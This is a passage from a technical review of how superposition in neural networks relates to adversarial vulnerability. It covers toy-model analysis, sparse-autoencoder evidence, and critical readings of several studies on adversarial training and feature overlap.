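The ReLU can remove some of this interference when features are sparse. A network that has to store two features in one dimension can give them the directions +1 and −1, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, so the readout of the second is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. This fails only when both features are active at once, which is rare if they are sparse. With more features, a negative bias b can also cancel small amounts of positive interference. The network stores more features as they become sparser.

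Whether a feature can be recovered therefore depends on how the network reads it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU readout recovers both features in this example almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each. They also warn that a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts isn't proof of superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular features also produces such neurons.

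### How overlap amplifies an attack

Suppose k features have directions of length 1, spread evenly over n dimensions. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. The L2 perturbation of size 1 that changes this readout most is proportional to the list of overlaps, and the change equals the length of that list:

$$\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}=\sqrt{k/n}.$$

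The right-hand side follows because evenly spread directions satisfy WWᵀ = (k/n)I, where I is the identity matrix.

With no overlap, the largest change in the readout is 1. In 20 dimensions, it is 1.22 for 30 features and 2.24 for 100. With 100 features, the typical overlap is only about 0.2. The attacker changes feature i by 0.45 and each of the other 99 by about 0.09. Each of those 99 changes moves the readout by less than 0.02, but together they contribute 1.79 of the 2.24. Ordinary inputs cause much less interference because few features are active and their effects partly cancel.

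The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification theory amplify attacks in much the same way. The network in their model has enough capacity to represent every pattern, so it can remove the mixtures with almost no loss. But a network that overlaps its features because it has too few dimensions can't eliminate the overlap without losing some features.

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm. Gradient attacks worked badly on the sparsest inputs, where the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and the gradient vanishes, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A possible reason is that the squared error in a single readout grows in proportion to k/n, as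 in the worked example.

They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition. Eliminating superposition took attacks with 80% of the input's norm, which they considered unreasonably large. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition changes adversarial vulnerability, and vice versa. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the chance that each feature was active from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack.

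This experiment changes superposition only indirectly. The networks with more superposition also received sparser inputs, and the attacks used those inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through.

To test the other direction, they trained the same networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The robust networks kept much the same geometric pattern of overlaps as standard networks trained at the same sparsity.

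The number of features doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicts, and standard networks were less vulnerable when they stored their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are harder to exploit than others.

The ReLU probably helps explain the dip. An attack on an antipodal pair disturbs both readouts equally, but when one feature is active, the ReLU holds the other at zero, so half of the squared disturbance never reaches the output. The √(k/n) formula does not include this effect, so it gives the same value for antipodal pairs as for any other even arrangement of 40 features in 20 dimensions.

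Gorton and Lewis also compared one robust and one non-robust network, and found that the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the non-robust one. That alone doesn't show that adversarial training improved how the features are arranged. A network with 100 evenly spread features would halve its average overlap just by dropping about a quarter of them, if the dropped features count as having no overlap.

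### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations a as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a+b),\qquad a'=\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The list z is longer than a, but most of its entries are zero for any one input. Training minimises the difference between a and a′. To keep z sparse, it either adds a penalty on the total activation or allows only a fixed number of active entries.

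Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks from Salman and colleagues' ImageNet collection, with L2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Whether they allowed 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations with less error. They interpret this as less superposition, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. (The layer widths the paper lists, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18's final stage has 512.)

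Differences in an autoencoder's reconstruction error could also come from the number of features active per image. Suppose two layers each have 500 features at right angles, so the features don't interfere in either layer. An image activates 20 features in one layer and 60 equally strong ones in the other. An autoencoder limited to 32 active entries can reconstruct the first layer perfectly, but it must miss 28 of the 60 features in the second, or nearly half the signal. Adversarial training makes networks ignore some fine detail, so it might well reduce the number of active features without changing how much they overlap.

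Robust activations might also contain less of the irregular variation that no small set of directions can capture. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which rules out a difference in scale but does not rule out either of these explanations.

Low reconstruction error is also an imperfect sign that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which compares standard and adversarially trained language models, notes that good reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee that an autoencoder's features affect the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a result that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

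If attacks exploit interference, attacked images should activate more features. Gorton and Lewis counted the active autoencoder entries for 100,000 images in each condition.

| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

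PGD greatly increases the number of active features in the last stage, but interference isn't the only explanation that predicts this. If PGD adds fragile patterns that do indicate other classes, the features for those patterns should also become active. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary activations may also use more entries to describe unusual ones. The one-step attack hardly changes the count in the last stage, so any misclassifications it causes occur without many extra features becoming active there.

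### Attacks that follow the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied a classification task in which they could remove superposition completely. Each input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network with encoder Wₑ compresses the input into m dimensions and then scores each class c along a direction w_c. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

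The L2 perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because in any linear network the expression is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD should follow that gradient whether or not the features overlap.

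The tests that remove superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

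| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Both superposition and the number of classes increase along a row, and more classes make the task harder. Even with no superposition, robust accuracy was lower with five classes than with two. But compression matters far more in this task than the number of classes, since the network with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%, while the one with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%.

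Interference could also explain why perturbations made for one network fool another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. In the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned the true classes from perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happened because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

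Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation shifted the score of every class except the original and predicted ones. They correlated these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

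| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap influences which other classes an attack disturbs. An attack that changes the network's classification from "truck" to "car" may also lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship". But cutting the overlap by a factor of five hardly improved robust accuracy. As a share of the images the network classified correctly without an attack, robust accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

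Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed low. The same figures are evidence against overlap between class directions being the main weakness of these networks. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, could still be responsible. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

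For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. But Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that represents it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile otherwise.

### Does adversarial training drop the fragile features?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi joins the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in and therefore less superposition. His toy network has 100 features and 20 dimensions, like Gorton and Lewis's, but he multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. Standard training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

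The design makes this outcome hard to avoid. At a sparsity of 0.8, the published code keeps only random values above 0.8, so an active strong feature is between 4.8 and 6, while an active weak one is between 0.16 and 0.2. The average input norm is about 13, nearly all of it from the strong features. The attack budget is 10% of that norm, or about 1.3, which is more than six times the largest value a weak feature can take.

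The weak features also do little to reduce error on clean inputs. Dropping all 70 adds less than 0.5 to the average squared error, while dropping the 30 strong ones would add up to about 176. But keeping the weak features increases the error an attack can cause. In the evenly spread linear case, a perturbation of 1.3 can cause a total squared error of about 42 with 100 features, but only about 3.8 with 30. Adversarial training should therefore favor dropping features that contribute so little.

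The experiment therefore can't show whether adversarial training dropped the weak features because they were fragile or because they were unimportant. Elimadi could test this by weighting errors on those features 900 times as heavily in the loss, which would make them as important as the strong ones but just as easy to overwhelm as before. If adversarial training still dropped exactly those 70 features, fragility would be the more likely reason.

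Another of Elimadi's experiments suggests that a feature doesn't have to be fragile for adversarial training to drop it. When all 100 features followed the same distribution, adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. No feature was less robust than the others, so something else must explain why some were dropped, and interference is the obvious candidate. Elimadi chose sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90 because the difference appears consistently in that range, so the result may not hold outside it.

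He also reports that the features the network kept tended to form antipodal pairs, which would mean that adversarial training changes how features are arranged as well as how many are kept. This is less certain, because the paper's formula for interference uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units, rather than WᵀW, which compares the 100 features.

### Robust networks with more features

If robustness required less superposition, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary entry. Their estimate of the number of effective features is

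$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, the count is about 2.6. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, whether adversarial training increased or reduced the number of effective features depended on the task and the size of the network. The number rose by up to 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them.

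Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by up to half, and raised the number in the deepest layers to up to four times its original value. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features for defence if they have spare capacity and otherwise reduce them.

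This finding needn't contradict Gorton and Lewis's result for the same architecture, because they used ImageNet, whose thousand classes leave a ResNet-18 much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the finding does mean that a network can become more robust while its deep layers represent more features. The losses in the early layers may matter more, since Siddiqui and Breuel found that robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on adversarial training of those layers.

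The count is an indirect measure of superposition. It rises when activity spreads more evenly over the dictionary, even if the overlaps stay the same. An autoencoder can inflate it by splitting one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as a literal number of features. Some of their results don't fit the capacity-based account. With three classes, for example, moderate adversarial training increased the count and stronger training reduced it.

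### Fewer features or better-arranged ones

Adversarial training could reduce interference by dropping features or by rearranging the ones it keeps. In the linear case with an L2 budget, rearranging k directions of length 1 in n dimensions cannot bring the average squared sensitivity of the readouts below k/n. Evenly spread features already reach that minimum.

The arrangement of features matters more under other norms. Suppose an attacker can change all 40 features in a 20-dimensional layer by up to 1 each. If the features are in antipodal pairs, each overlaps with only one other, so its readout changes by at most 2. If each feature instead overlapped with all the others by about 0.16, its readout could change by about 7. Both arrangements have two features per dimension, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a layer is, and the difference can be large. This example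 limits changes to features, which isn't the same as an L-infinity limit on pixels.

Experiments on toy networks could test whether adversarial training needs to rearrange features or only drop some of them. A researcher could fix the length of every feature's direction at 1 during adversarial training, so that the network couldn't drop any. Any gain in robustness would then have to come from the angles between features or from the biases. The opposite test would delete features from a standard network, leave the remaining directions where they are and refit only the biases. If this network were as robust as an adversarially trained one with the same number of features, rearrangement would be unnecessary. Gorton and Lewis found that robust networks are more robust than their feature count predicts, which suggests that the network with deleted features would be less robust.

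For real networks, Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and an adversarially trained network. If adversarial training works by dropping features, some dictionary entries should be active only in the standard network. If it works by rearranging them, the same entries should be active in both but overlap less in the robust one. Widening the layers would also help distinguish these explanations. If a network drops useful features only because it has too few dimensions, wider layers should restore those features and some of the lost clean accuracy.

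The most direct test would reduce the overlap in a standard network without adversarial training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) did this in language models and found that changing one feature was then less likely to affect others. The paper leaves open whether reducing overlap would also make a network harder to attack. Training an image classifier this way and testing it with AutoAttack would provide the intervention that Gorton and Lewis lacked in real networks. The training would have to reduce overlap throughout the network, since Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers gained almost nothing from less overlap just before the classifier.
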